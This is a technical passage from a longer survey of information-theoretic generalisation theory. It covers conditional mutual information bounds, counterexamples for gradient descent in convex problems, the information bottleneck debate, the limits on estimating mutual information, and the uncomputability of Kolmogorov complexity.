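The selector consists of $n$ coin flips, so the CMI is at most $n\ln 2$ nats, or one bit per pair. At that maximum, the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$, which is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the weights reveal less than 0.72 bits per pair. The CMI also never exceeds $I(S;W)$, but its bound has a larger constant, so that bound is tighter only when the CMI is less than a quarter of $I(S;W)$.

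In the Gaussian mean example, the conditional mutual information (CMI) reaches its ceiling. The $2^n$ possible selections almost certainly all have different averages, so an observer with unlimited computing power can recover the whole selector from the pool and the returned point. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2020) note in *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* that the standard CMI bound doesn't strictly apply to this example, because the squared loss is unbounded. They also show that a generalised version applies but doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

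### Single examples and single losses

Yuheng Bu and colleagues obtained a finite bound for the Gaussian mean without adding noise. They measured the information that the weights carry about each training example separately, $I(W;Z_i)$, and averaged the resulting bounds. One example among 10,000 has little influence on the sample mean, and the randomness of the other 9,999 obscures it. The table gives the results in one dimension for $v=1$ and $n=10{,}000$.

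| Quantity | Information in nats | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set, plain average | infinite | none |
| Whole training set, noise of variance 1/n | 0.35 | 0.012 |
| CMI, plain average | 6,931 | does not shrink with n |
| One example, plain average | 0.00005 | 0.014 |
| True gap | – | 0.0002 |

Zhou, Tian and Liu say the CMI fails here because the observer knows the whole pool. If the observer sees only one pair, the other examples again act as noise, and the CMI is smaller. Their bound uses this smaller quantity and has the same order as Bu's, with a better constant.

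Other variants replace the weights with the network's predictions on the pool, its losses, or just the difference between the two losses in each pair. Each of these is a function of the one before, and processing can't add information, so each step gives a smaller quantity and a tighter bound. A difference between two losses is also a single number, so its information is much easier to estimate than that of millions of weights.

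The last of these quantities equals the gap when an algorithm makes no training errors and the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Wang and Mao (2023) prove in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* that, in this case, the average error on new data is exactly the average number of bits per pair that the loss difference gives about the selector. The loss difference would therefore give 0.1425 bits per pair for an algorithm with the Inception network's test error on true labels, and 0.9022 for one with its test error on random labels.

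This equality is close to a restatement, because counting the observer's bits is the same as counting test errors. The observer gains a full bit when the network mislabels one member of a pair, since that member must be the unused one, and learns nothing when the network labels both correctly. The result is therefore exact, but it doesn't explain why a network makes few test errors.

The example shows where the square-root bounds lose accuracy. The average test error is 14.25%, but the square root of twice the information gives a limit of 44%. Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, note that the usual proofs drop a factor that depends on the size of the loss differences. An accurate network has few such differences, so this factor is small and may vanish as $n$ grows. Keeping it reduces the limit to 24%.

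### An exact formula for the Gibbs algorithm

Gholamali Aminian and colleagues published a less trivial equality in 2021. It concerns the *Gibbs algorithm*, which draws its weights at random with probability

$$P(w\mid S)=\frac{\pi(w)\,e^{-\gamma \hat L(w,S)}}{Z(S)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is a prior, $\hat L$ is the average training loss, and $Z(S)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger $\gamma$ gives a stronger preference for weights with low training loss. The average gap is

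$$\mathbb{E}[g(W,S)]=\frac{I_{\text{SKL}}(S;W)}{\gamma}.$$

The numerator is the *symmetrised information*, the sum of two divergences between the trained pair $(S,W)$ and an independent pair $(S,W')$, one in each direction. The divergence of the trained pair from the independent one is the ordinary mutual information $I(S;W)$.

Adding the two divergences gives the average of $\ln P(W\mid S)$ for the trained pair minus the average of $\ln P(W'\mid S)$ for the independent pair. The logarithm is the sum of $\ln\pi(w)$, $-\gamma\hat L(w,S)$ and $-\ln Z(S)$. The first term depends only on the weights and the last only on the training set, so each has the same average for both pairs and cancels. The sum of the divergences is therefore $\gamma$ times the average gap, which is the average loss on $S$ of weights independent of $S$ minus the average loss on $S$ of weights trained on it.

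The noisy Gaussian mean is a Gibbs algorithm with a flat prior and $\gamma=1/(2\tau^2)$. Its symmetrised information is $2\gamma vd/n$, and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the true gap, $2vd/n$, for any amount of noise. As the noise shrinks, the information grows in proportion to $\gamma$ and the gap stays the same, so the weights can contain unlimited information about the training set even when the gap is small.

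The formula also gives a limit on the average gap that doesn't require measuring $I(S;W)$. It implies that $I(S;W)$ is at most $\gamma$ times the average gap, and substituting this into the Xu–Raginsky bound shows that the average gap is at most $2\sigma^2\gamma/n$. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 50,000 examples and $\gamma=5{,}000$, this limit is 0.05.

None of this applies to ordinary training. The cancellation requires the logarithm of the probability to be $-\gamma$ times the training loss, plus terms that depend only on the weights or only on the data. Stochastic gradient descent does not draw weights from such a distribution, and nobody knows a comparable expression for the distribution it does produce. If training is deterministic with continuous weights, the symmetrised information is infinite and there is no finite $\gamma$ to divide it by. Some noisy forms of gradient descent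 approach a Gibbs distribution, but only if they run long enough, which may be impractical for a deep network.

### Thresholds that cannot keep a secret

In 2018, Raef Bassily and colleagues proved that $I(S;W)$ can be large even for one of the simplest learning problems. Examples are points on a line, and every point at or above an unknown threshold has the label 1. One sensible algorithm estimates the threshold as the smallest training example with that label. It makes no training errors, and it mislabels a new point only if the point falls between the true threshold and the estimate. The probability of this is at most $1/(n+1)$ on average, or 0.002% with 50,000 examples. But the estimate is itself one of the training examples, so $I(S;W)$ is infinite when the points are drawn from a continuous distribution.

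Bassily and colleagues showed that for every algorithm that always returns a threshold consistent with its training data, some source makes the information about the training set grow without limit as the number of possible points increases. The class of thresholds has a VC dimension of 1, so the classical theory still guarantees a small gap in all these cases.

CMI solves the problem because the observer already has the pool of $2n$ points, so identifying the published example takes at most $\ln(2n)$ nats, or 11.5 when $n$ is 50,000. The square-root bound is then about 2%, and the sharper bound for algorithms without training errors is about 0.03%. A version of CMI based on predictions works for every threshold algorithm, because thresholds can label $2n$ points in only $2n+1$ ways.

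### Gradient descent

The CMI bound also fails when the weights have many dimensions. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) studies *stochastic convex optimisation*, in which the loss is a convex function of the weights with slope at most $L$, and the weights stay within distance $R$ of the origin. With suitable settings, gradient descent comes within about $LR/\sqrt n$ of the best possible expected loss, whatever the dimension. For these problems the CMI bound becomes $LR\sqrt{8\,\text{CMI}/n}$.

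In one of their counterexamples, each data point $z$ has $2n^2$ coordinates, with a 1 in a random position and zeros elsewhere. The loss is minus the inner product of $w$ and $z$, with $L=R=1$. After $n^2$ steps of size $1/(n\sqrt n)$, gradient descent has put a weight of about $1/\sqrt n$ on each coordinate that occurred in training and zero on the rest. The loss is about $-1/\sqrt n$ on training examples and close to zero on new ones, so with 10,000 examples the gap is about 0.01. But in nearly every pair in the pool, the training example can be identified from its non-zero weight. The CMI is therefore close to its maximum, and the bound is about 2.35, far above the actual gap.

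Noise rescued the Gaussian mean, and many analyses of deep networks add Gaussian noise to the final weights. Haghifam and colleagues built a second counterexample to test this approach:

- Each data point is a list of fair coin flips, and the number of coordinates is about $1.5n^2\cdot2^n$. There are so many that roughly $1.5n^2$ coordinates are zero in every training example, purely by chance.
- The loss has a term that pulls weights back to zero wherever the training data contain a 1, and another that pushes weights away from zero. On the all-zero coordinates nothing pulls them back, so those weights end up one step from zero and the rest stay much closer.
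- An observer can therefore read off the all-zero coordinates. The training member of each pair is zero on all of them, and the chance that the other member is too is vanishingly small.

Noise could hide these coordinates only if it were about as large as the step, and adding that much noise to exponentially many coordinates would make the loss much worse. Noise small enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged does not hide them. The bound therefore stays above a constant for every noise level, even one chosen with full knowledge of the source, while the true gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. PAC-Bayes bounds and the individual-sample and loss-based variants provably fail in similar ways.

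The second construction is extreme, needing about 630 million coordinates for 20 training examples. The first needs only $2n^2$, so the bounds without noise can fail even when the number of coordinates isn't exponential in $n$. Both constructions are worst cases for a particular loss and source. Haghifam and colleagues note that information bounds have given non-vacuous guarantees for neural networks trained by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise at every step. Their results show that the bounds can't account for gradient descent's guarantee on all convex problems, but don't establish how well the bounds do on a particular network and dataset.

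### Every accurate algorithm

Roi Livni proved in 2023 that in some convex problems, $I(S;W)$ must grow with the dimension for any algorithm that comes close to the best expected loss, although the number of examples needed does not. So for $I(S;W)$, these counterexamples can't be explained just by gradient descent keeping more information than it needs.

In the noisy Gaussian mean example, let $v=1/d$, so that the examples have about the same overall spread in any dimension, and fix the total noise $d\tau^2$ at some small value $\varepsilon^2$. The gap is then $2/n$ whatever the dimension, but the information is $\tfrac d2\ln(1+1/(n\varepsilon^2))$, which grows in proportion to $d$. The variation of the loss, $\sigma^2$, shrinks as $1/d$, which offsets this growth. A bound that replaces $\sigma^2$ with a fixed constant, such as the range of the loss, lacks this offset and becomes useless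 once $d$ is much larger than $n$.

In 2024, Idan Attias and colleagues extended the result to CMI. The loss in their problem is again minus an inner product, and the examples have coordinates of $\pm1/\sqrt D$, where the dimension $D$ is at least of order $n^4\log n$. Each coordinate has a slight hidden bias towards plus or minus, which the algorithm has to detect. For $L=R=1$, they proved that any algorithm that gets within $\epsilon$ of the best expected loss has a CMI at least of order $1/\epsilon^2$ for some choice of biases. The number of examples needed for that accuracy is also of order $1/\epsilon^2$, so an algorithm that uses no more data than necessary has a CMI proportional to $n$, and the bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

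They also concluded that accuracy in these problems requires the weights to reveal training examples. For suitable biases, an adversary who knows the source can use the final weights to identify a large part of the training set, with little risk of mistaking an unused example for a training example.

### Stability in place of a constant

The convex CMI bound multiplies the information by $LR$, which doesn't shrink with $n$. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, replace this constant with a measure of *stability*, such as the largest change $\beta$ in the loss on any example when someone swaps one training example for another. One of their bounds on the gap is

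$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{I(W;Z_i)}.$$

In the counterexample with a single 1 per data point, $\beta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Wang and Mao also define a new form of CMI that is at most $\ln 2$ per example. With this CMI, the bound is also of order $1/\sqrt n$, which matches the true gap. They state that this also resolves the second counterexample. The guarantee applies to the original gradient descent, without added noise or compression.

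However, the information is as large as before, and all of the improvement comes from $\beta$. Stability alone limits the gap to $\beta$, so including the information doesn't improve the bound in these examples. Combining the two is more useful when the algorithm is unstable. Suppose every example is one of two opposite points, equally likely, and the algorithm moves as far as it can towards whichever is more common. Changing one example can reverse the output, so $\beta$ has its maximum value, $2LR$. But the output carries at most one bit of information about the training set, so the bound is at most $2LR/\sqrt n$, which is within a small constant factor of the true gap.

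Stability doesn't settle the results of Livni and Attias in general, because they cover all accurate algorithms, including unstable ones.

### Projection and quantisation

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, which appeared in October 2025, deal with those results by measuring the information in a compressed copy of the weights:

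1. Multiply the weights by a random matrix that reduces them to a few dimensions.
2. Round the result or add noise to it, and compute the CMI of this short version.
3. Map the short version back to the original space, and measure how much its average gap differs from that of the original weights.
4. Add that difference to the CMI bound for the short version.

For Attias's problem, the resulting limit is $8LR/\sqrt n$ for every algorithm, every source and any number of dimensions. The proof needs only a projection onto one dimension, because the gap depends on the weights only through one inner product, and a random projection preserves inner products on average. The same limit covers Attias's strongly convex variant and Livni's problem, because their losses differ from the loss in Attias's original problem only by squared terms that don't affect the gap. The limit applies to the original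 algorithm, since the compressed copy is used only in the proof.

This refutes the claim that CMI methods can't handle these problems, but it explains little. In Attias's problem, the gap is $L$ times the inner product of the weights with the difference between the sample mean and the true mean. The weights have length at most $R$, and the sample mean is within $1/\sqrt n$ of the true mean on average, so the gap is at most $LR/\sqrt n$. This two-line argument gives a limit eight times tighter without measuring any information. For a wider family of non-convex problems, Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain a limit that shrinks more slowly, as $n^{-1/4}$.

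| Counterexample | Quantity that fails | Repair | Algorithm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (Bassily) | I(S;W) | CMI based on predictions | original |
| Gradient descent (Haghifam) | I(S;W) and CMI | stability | original |
| Growth with dimension (Livni) | I(S;W) | projection and quantisation | original |
| Accuracy against CMI (Attias) | CMI | projection and quantisation | original |
| Memorisation (Attias) | – | projection and quantisation | modified |

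The result on memorisation is weaker because it changes the algorithm. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that for any algorithm in Attias's problem, the version that projects, compresses and maps back its weights has nearly the same average gap, yet no adversary can reliably pick out a fixed share of its training examples. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. But a small gap doesn't guarantee a low loss, so they use a separate theorem to show that the expected loss also stays close. The modified weights also leave the region that Attias's theorem requires, because their average squared length grows at least as fast as $n^3$. Attias's conclusion therefore still holds for accurate algorithms that keep their weights within that region.

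## Information in hidden layers and the difficulty of estimating it

The *information bottleneck* is a theory about a network's hidden layers, while the bounds in the previous section concern its weights. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed it in 1999 as a way to summarise one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. For a classifier, the summary $Z$ should discard as much as possible of the input $X$ but keep what helps to predict the label $Y$:

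$$\min\; I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for one bit about the label. For example, if half the pictures show a cat and half show a truck, and $\beta$ is above 1, the best summary is the label itself, which keeps one bit about the picture and gives one bit about the label.

In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks solve this problem implicitly, layer by layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), tested the idea on small networks that sorted 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. They divided the range of each neuron's output, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins, recorded which bin each output fell into, and calculated both kinds of information from the counts. They repeated this with 50 random sets of starting weights.

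The plots showed a short *fitting* phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and then a much longer *compression* phase, in which they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby hypothesised that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression, and that compression causes networks to generalise well.

### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. They then changed the *activation function*, which converts a neuron's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output levels off near −1 and 1. They replaced it with ReLU, which is more common in practice. ReLU outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive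 ones unchanged. With ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different estimator.

They explained the difference with a single tanh neuron, whose input is a Gaussian random number multiplied by a weight. The table shows how much information the neuron's output, sorted into 30 bins, carries about the input.

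| Weight | Binned information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 1.2 bits |

At a weight of 1, the neuron's outputs spread almost evenly over the bins. At a weight of 100, nearly all of them fall into the two end bins, so the bin indicates little more than the sign of the input. Weights usually grow during training, so the binned information falls. But the neuron loses no information, because different inputs still give different outputs at every weight. With ReLU, positive outputs spread out further as the weight grows, and the binned information keeps rising.

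Saxe and colleagues also tested the causal claims. Training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of sampling, gave about as much compression as stochastic gradient descent. They found networks that generalised without compressing and others that compressed without generalising. They found no compression in deep linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly under an assumed level of noise.

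One of their experiments partly supports the original intuition. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs, but this happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input could still rise. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Marylou Gabrié and colleagues that found compression even with ReLU when the task mixed relevant and irrelevant information. The activation function alone therefore doesn't determine whether compression occurs, but a compression phase is not a general feature of training.

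### Infinite or constant information

The deeper problem is that $I(X;Z)$ usually can't change during training. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same hidden outputs. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, set out the two cases for activation functions that always increase, such as tanh:

- If the input is continuous, the information is infinite, for the same reason as in the Gaussian mean example without noise.
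- If the input has finitely many values, the information is constant. For almost every setting of the weights, no two inputs produce exactly the same outputs, so the layer identifies the input completely.

The second case applies to the original experiment. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, every layer, even one with only two neurons, holds 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. The rise and fall in the plots came from the binning. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with narrower bins, the estimates approached 12 bits throughout training.

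This result may not apply to ReLU, which maps all negative totals to zero and so can merge different inputs. But wherever the true information is infinite or constant, a finite, changing estimate depends on bins or noise that aren't part of the network. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function, and therefore generalise identically, but whose hidden layers have different information about the input once noise is added. For instance, doubling the weights into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the layer's signal twice as large relative to the noise.

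### Clusters

Goldfeld and colleagues made $I(X;Z)$ meaningful by adding a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and use. Because this noise is part of the network, the quantity is finite and depends on the weights. Moderate noise did little harm to accuracy. A convolutional network for MNIST made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 at a noise level of 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5.

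In a noisy network, the information a hidden layer carries about the input depends on how many groups of inputs remain distinguishable through the noise. One example is a tanh neuron with four possible inputs, three of which share a label. If the inputs are equally likely and their outputs are far apart, the neuron's output carries 2 bits. If training pushes the three outputs with the same label together until the noise hides their differences, the output reveals only the label, which carries 0.81 bits. Compression in this example means that the outputs for inputs of the same class have formed a tight cluster.

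In experiments by Goldfeld and colleagues, the information rose and fell with the degree of clustering, whether or not there was a compression phase. Clusters also formed in deterministic networks, and the binned estimates measured this clustering. The 2017 plots therefore showed a real change in the geometry of the hidden layers, but not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

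### An encoder that memorises

Even if researchers could measure $I(X;Z)$ perfectly, a low value would not guarantee a small generalisation gap. The reason for expecting one is similar to the Occam bound. Call the layers up to $Z$ the *encoder*. If the encoder is fixed in advance and has only $K$ possible outputs, the remaining layers can do no more than assign a label to each output. With two labels, that leaves $2^K$ classifiers, which a code can distinguish with $K$ bits. An encoder that keeps $I(X;Z)$ bits uses very roughly $2^{I(X;Z)}$ different outputs. This reasoning led Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues to conjecture in 2019 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

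$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)}+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The conjecture doesn't account for the fact that training also chooses the encoder. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) describes an encoder that maps every training input to its label. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures, half of cats and half of trucks, and the encoder outputs "cat" for any picture it hasn't seen. It makes no training errors, but it is wrong on about half of all new pictures. Its output has only two values, so it contains at most one bit of information about the input, and on the training set it solves the bottleneck problem perfectly. At 99% confidence, the conjecture would limit its generalisation gap to about 6 percentage points, but the actual gap is about 50.

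Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also found that, when the encoder is fixed, low entropy in its output does not guarantee that a learner needs few examples. Suppose one output occurs 99% of the time and the other 1% is spread evenly over a vast number of rare outputs. The entropy can be as low as one bit even with more than $2^{90}$ rare outputs. A learner quickly reaches an error of 1% by getting the common case right, but if the rare labels follow no pattern, halving that error would take impossibly many examples. They prove that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the entropy divided by the target error.

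### Counting the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding a term for how much the encoder itself depends on the training set. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $S$ the training set, their limit on the gap is, leaving out constants and logarithms, of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+I(\phi;S)}{n}}.$$

The first term measures only the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label, so it can be zero without harming accuracy. It also enters the limit directly, not as an exponent. The second term accounts for the memorising encoder, whose table lists every training picture and so holds a great deal of information about $S$.

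The proof treats the algorithm as choosing from about $2^{I(\phi;S)}$ likely encoders. It proves a bound for each encoder as if it were fixed in advance, then combines these with the union bound. The theorem lets $Z$ be any layer and uses the one that gives the lowest bound. Deeper encoders contain more weights, so they can hold more information about the training set, but their outputs usually hold less about the input. At the output layer, the only information term left is the whole network's information about the training set, as in the $I(S;W)$ bounds. The bottleneck term therefore improves the bound only if, at some earlier layer, the two information terms add up to less than this single term.

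Kawaguchi and colleagues assume that inputs and encoders take finitely many values, as they do on a computer. They extend their bound to continuous inputs by binning the layer's outputs and adding twice the largest change in loss that the binning can cause. Wider bins lower the estimated information but raise this penalty, so widening them can't tighten the bound indefinitely.

The repair makes the bottleneck theory rigorous but also dependent on the information in the weights. Yang and colleagues prove that a short average description of the weights also limits the added term, and so controls the part of the problem that the original theory omitted. Kawaguchi and colleagues themselves say that controlling the bottleneck is one way to limit the generalisation gap, but not a necessary one.

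### Whether layer compression predicts generalisation

Across the 540 CIFAR-10 networks that Kawaguchi and colleagues trained, the estimates correlated with the generalisation gap, but the strength of the correlation depended on how they combined the layers. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss.

| Quantity | Combined over layers by | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
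| Information about the input | average | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Information about the input | minimum | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| With encoder term, given the label | average | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| With encoder term, given the label | minimum | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The encoder term clearly helps when the minimum is used, which is the choice the theorem supports. In rank correlation, however, the combined measure is barely better than the plain average of the information about the input. Because these networks are deterministic, the information estimates also rely on noise added only for the measurement. Kawaguchi and colleagues tried two ways of setting the noise level, and one predicted the generalisation gap better than the other.

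Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided artificial noise by training networks whose fully connected hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible outputs, so its information about the input is finite and equals the entropy of those outputs. They could estimate this entropy by counting how often each output occurred, but only for narrow layers. With too many neurons, every sample gives a different output and the estimate is $\log_2 N$ for $N$ samples, whatever the true value. For 10,000 test pictures, that ceiling is 13.3 bits, and they consider estimates reliable for layers of up to about ten neurons. By this standard, the estimates in an earlier study of binary networks with 20-neuron layers were unreliable.

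Across 375 networks and four datasets, compression was common. In most experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. But the rank correlation between this information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86, depending on the architecture and dataset. A negative correlation means that more compressed layers went with better accuracy. On CIFAR-10 alone, one group of convolutional networks had a correlation of −0.64 and another had +0.49.

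Nothnagel and Geiger obtained the value of +0.86 from networks in which they varied the width of a narrow layer between two and ten neurons. Two binary neurons can pass on only four patterns, too few to separate ten classes, so reducing the information also reduced the accuracy. They point out that a layer can compress by discarding irrelevant details or by losing what the task requires. They used small networks and compared compression with accuracy, not with the generalisation gap, but their results contradict the general claim that compressed layers perform better.

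Geometric measures of hidden layers may be more useful. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Alessio Ansuini and colleagues, who estimated how many dimensions the hidden outputs actually vary in. In image networks, this number first rose and then fell sharply with depth, and networks with lower values in the late layers tended to generalise better. This fits the finding about clusters and doesn't require estimating mutual information. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) derives error bounds in which information lost inside the network is only one of three factors, alongside the largest possible loss and the entropy of the features given the label.

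### How much information samples can certify

Adding noise to a network makes $I(X;Z)$ finite, but researchers still have to estimate it from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimation method. Consider a procedure that takes $N$ samples of two variables and returns a number. Suppose that for every possible distribution, with at least 99% probability, the true mutual information is at least that number. Such a procedure is a *distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound*. If $N$ is at least 50, then with at least 96% probability it returns no more than

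$$2\ln N+5 \text{ nats},$$

however large the true information is.

The proof resembles the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If a variable has many more than $N^2$ equally likely values, $N$ samples will probably all be different, so they can't show whether the variable has a hundred times $N^2$ values or infinitely many. A reliable procedure has to allow for the smaller number, so it can't guarantee an entropy above about $2\ln N$ plus a constant. For discrete variables, mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it, and a binning argument extends the result to continuous variables.

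To certify 100 nats, or about 144 bits, $2\ln N+5$ must reach 100, so $\ln N=47.5$ and $N$ is about $4\times10^{20}$. For CIFAR-10's 60,000 pictures, the most that can be certified is about 27 nats, and doubling the number of pictures would raise that limit by only 1.4 nats.

The theorem concerns lower bounds, whereas a generalisation bound needs an upper limit on the information. Upper limits are easier to obtain if the noise is known. In the first layer of a noisy network, the output's entropy given the input is the entropy of the added noise. The average code length of any probability model of the outputs, measured on fresh samples, gives an upper limit on their total entropy. Subtracting the noise entropy then gives an upper limit on the information. But to show that a layer has compressed from 100 nats to 50, researchers must prove that it once held 100, which the theorem rules out at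 practical sample sizes unless they make assumptions about the distribution.

### What practical estimators give up

*Neural estimators* train a network to distinguish real pairs of values from shuffled ones. The best known, MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), gives each pair a score $f$ and maximises the average score of real pairs minus $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{f}]$ over shuffled pairs. The exact value of this expression never exceeds the mutual information, but its estimate from samples can. For example, if one shuffled pair in a million has a score of 100, the second term is at least 86 nats. A few thousand samples would probably include no such pair, and the estimate would then be far too high. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate.

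They compared several estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose true information is known. Each training step used 128 samples. The table gives the results in nats.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive predictive coding | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

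Contrastive predictive coding estimates mutual information by training a model to identify a sample's real partner in a set of candidates. Its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, so with 128 candidates the limit is $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$ nats. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) can give higher estimates but is unstable.

McAllester and Stratos's own method, the *difference of entropies*, fits one probability model to a variable alone and another to the same variable given the other variable in the pair, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. The result isn't guaranteed to be an upper or lower limit on the true information, because both losses are upper limits and their difference may be too high or too low. For shuffled pairs of news articles, where the true information is zero, the method gave −2.4 bits, although mutual information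 can't be negative. It did very well on the Gaussian data, but its models there had the right form or nearly so, and McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator using the true answer.

*Kernel estimators* place a small Gaussian bump around each observed hidden output and calculate the information as if the bumps were real noise. For a deterministic network, the answer depends on the chosen width of the bumps. In Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks, the width matches the noise added to the network, but the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For one of their small networks, the theorem required four billion samples to guarantee an error of 10% of the plot's vertical scale. They used four million, which gave no such guarantee, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

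*Sliced estimators* estimate a different quantity in place of mutual information. Sliced mutual information, which Ziv Goldfeld and Kristjan Greenewald proposed in 2021, is the mutual information between projections of the two variables onto random lines, averaged over many pairs of lines. Each projection is a single number, which makes estimation much easier, but the result can be very different from the original mutual information. For the Gaussian variables with 106 nats of mutual information, the sliced value is only about 0.003 nats, because two random lines in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and the projections onto them are almost unrelated. Processing can also increase sliced mutual information, so a layer can have more sliced information about the input than the layer before it. A rise or fall between layers therefore doesn't show whether the network has discarded information.

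## Why the shortest description cannot be found

Every description length measured for a network so far is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. No program can compute that shortest length in general. If only fast programs count as descriptions, the length becomes computable, but computing it probably takes far too long. Even when the data determine a short rule, a learner may have no feasible way to find it.

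### The Berry argument

No program computes Kolmogorov complexity, and the proof is a version of a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to a librarian, G. G. Berry. The paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twelve words". That phrase describes the number in eleven words. In English, the paradox arises because "describe" is vague. In the proof, "describe" means "print with a computer program".

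1. Suppose some program does compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. Choose a number $N$, and write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds $N$.
2. The search always succeeds, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of $N$ bits or fewer.
3. The second program consists of the first program, some fixed instructions and the number $N$. Say that the fixed parts take 8,000 bits. Stating $N$ takes only about $2\log_2 N$ more, or 40 bits if $N$ is a million.
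4. A program of 8,040 bits has then printed a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

If the fixed parts are longer, a larger $N$ gives the same contradiction.

Upper limits on the complexity of a string are still easy to find. A computer can run all programs in turns, a few steps each, and note the length of any program that prints the string and halts. The shortest length noted eventually reaches the true complexity. But nobody can tell in general when that has happened, because shorter programs may still be running, and no method can decide for every program whether it will halt. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses a computable version of complexity that caps each program's time and memory, and its value falls towards the true complexity as the caps rise.

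### Chaitin's limit

Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that lower bounds on complexity mostly cannot be proved either. For any formal system whose proofs a computer can check, there is a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above $N$, then prints that string. If the checker and search instructions take 8,000 bits and specifying $N=10{,}000$ takes about 30 more, the program is about 8,030 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string of complexity at most about 8,030, so the proven statement would be false. Therefore, if the system proves no false statements of this kind, it contains no proof that any string has complexity above 10,000.

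The exact ceiling depends on the axioms and the universal computer, but every such system has one. Nearly all long strings have a complexity above it. By the counting argument from the first section, the string produced by a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 999,900, but no one can prove this for the particular string that came up.

Researchers can therefore show that a network has a short description by producing one, but they can't prove that a particular network has no description shorter than a given length once that length passes a certain threshold. If a compression bound is loose, they generally can't establish whether the network is hard to compress or the code is inefficient. This limit doesn't apply to statements about averages, because a counting argument shows that nearly all sets of random CIFAR-10 labels have no short description.

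### Circuits, programs and NP-hardness

Limiting the running time makes the shortest description computable. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. A computer can find it by running every program for $t(n)$ steps. But at $10^{18}$ programs per second, running just the 100-bit programs would take about 40,000 years, and the descriptions of trained networks are far longer than 100 bits. Whether the search is practical therefore depends on whether some method is much faster than trying every program.

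The class *NP* contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

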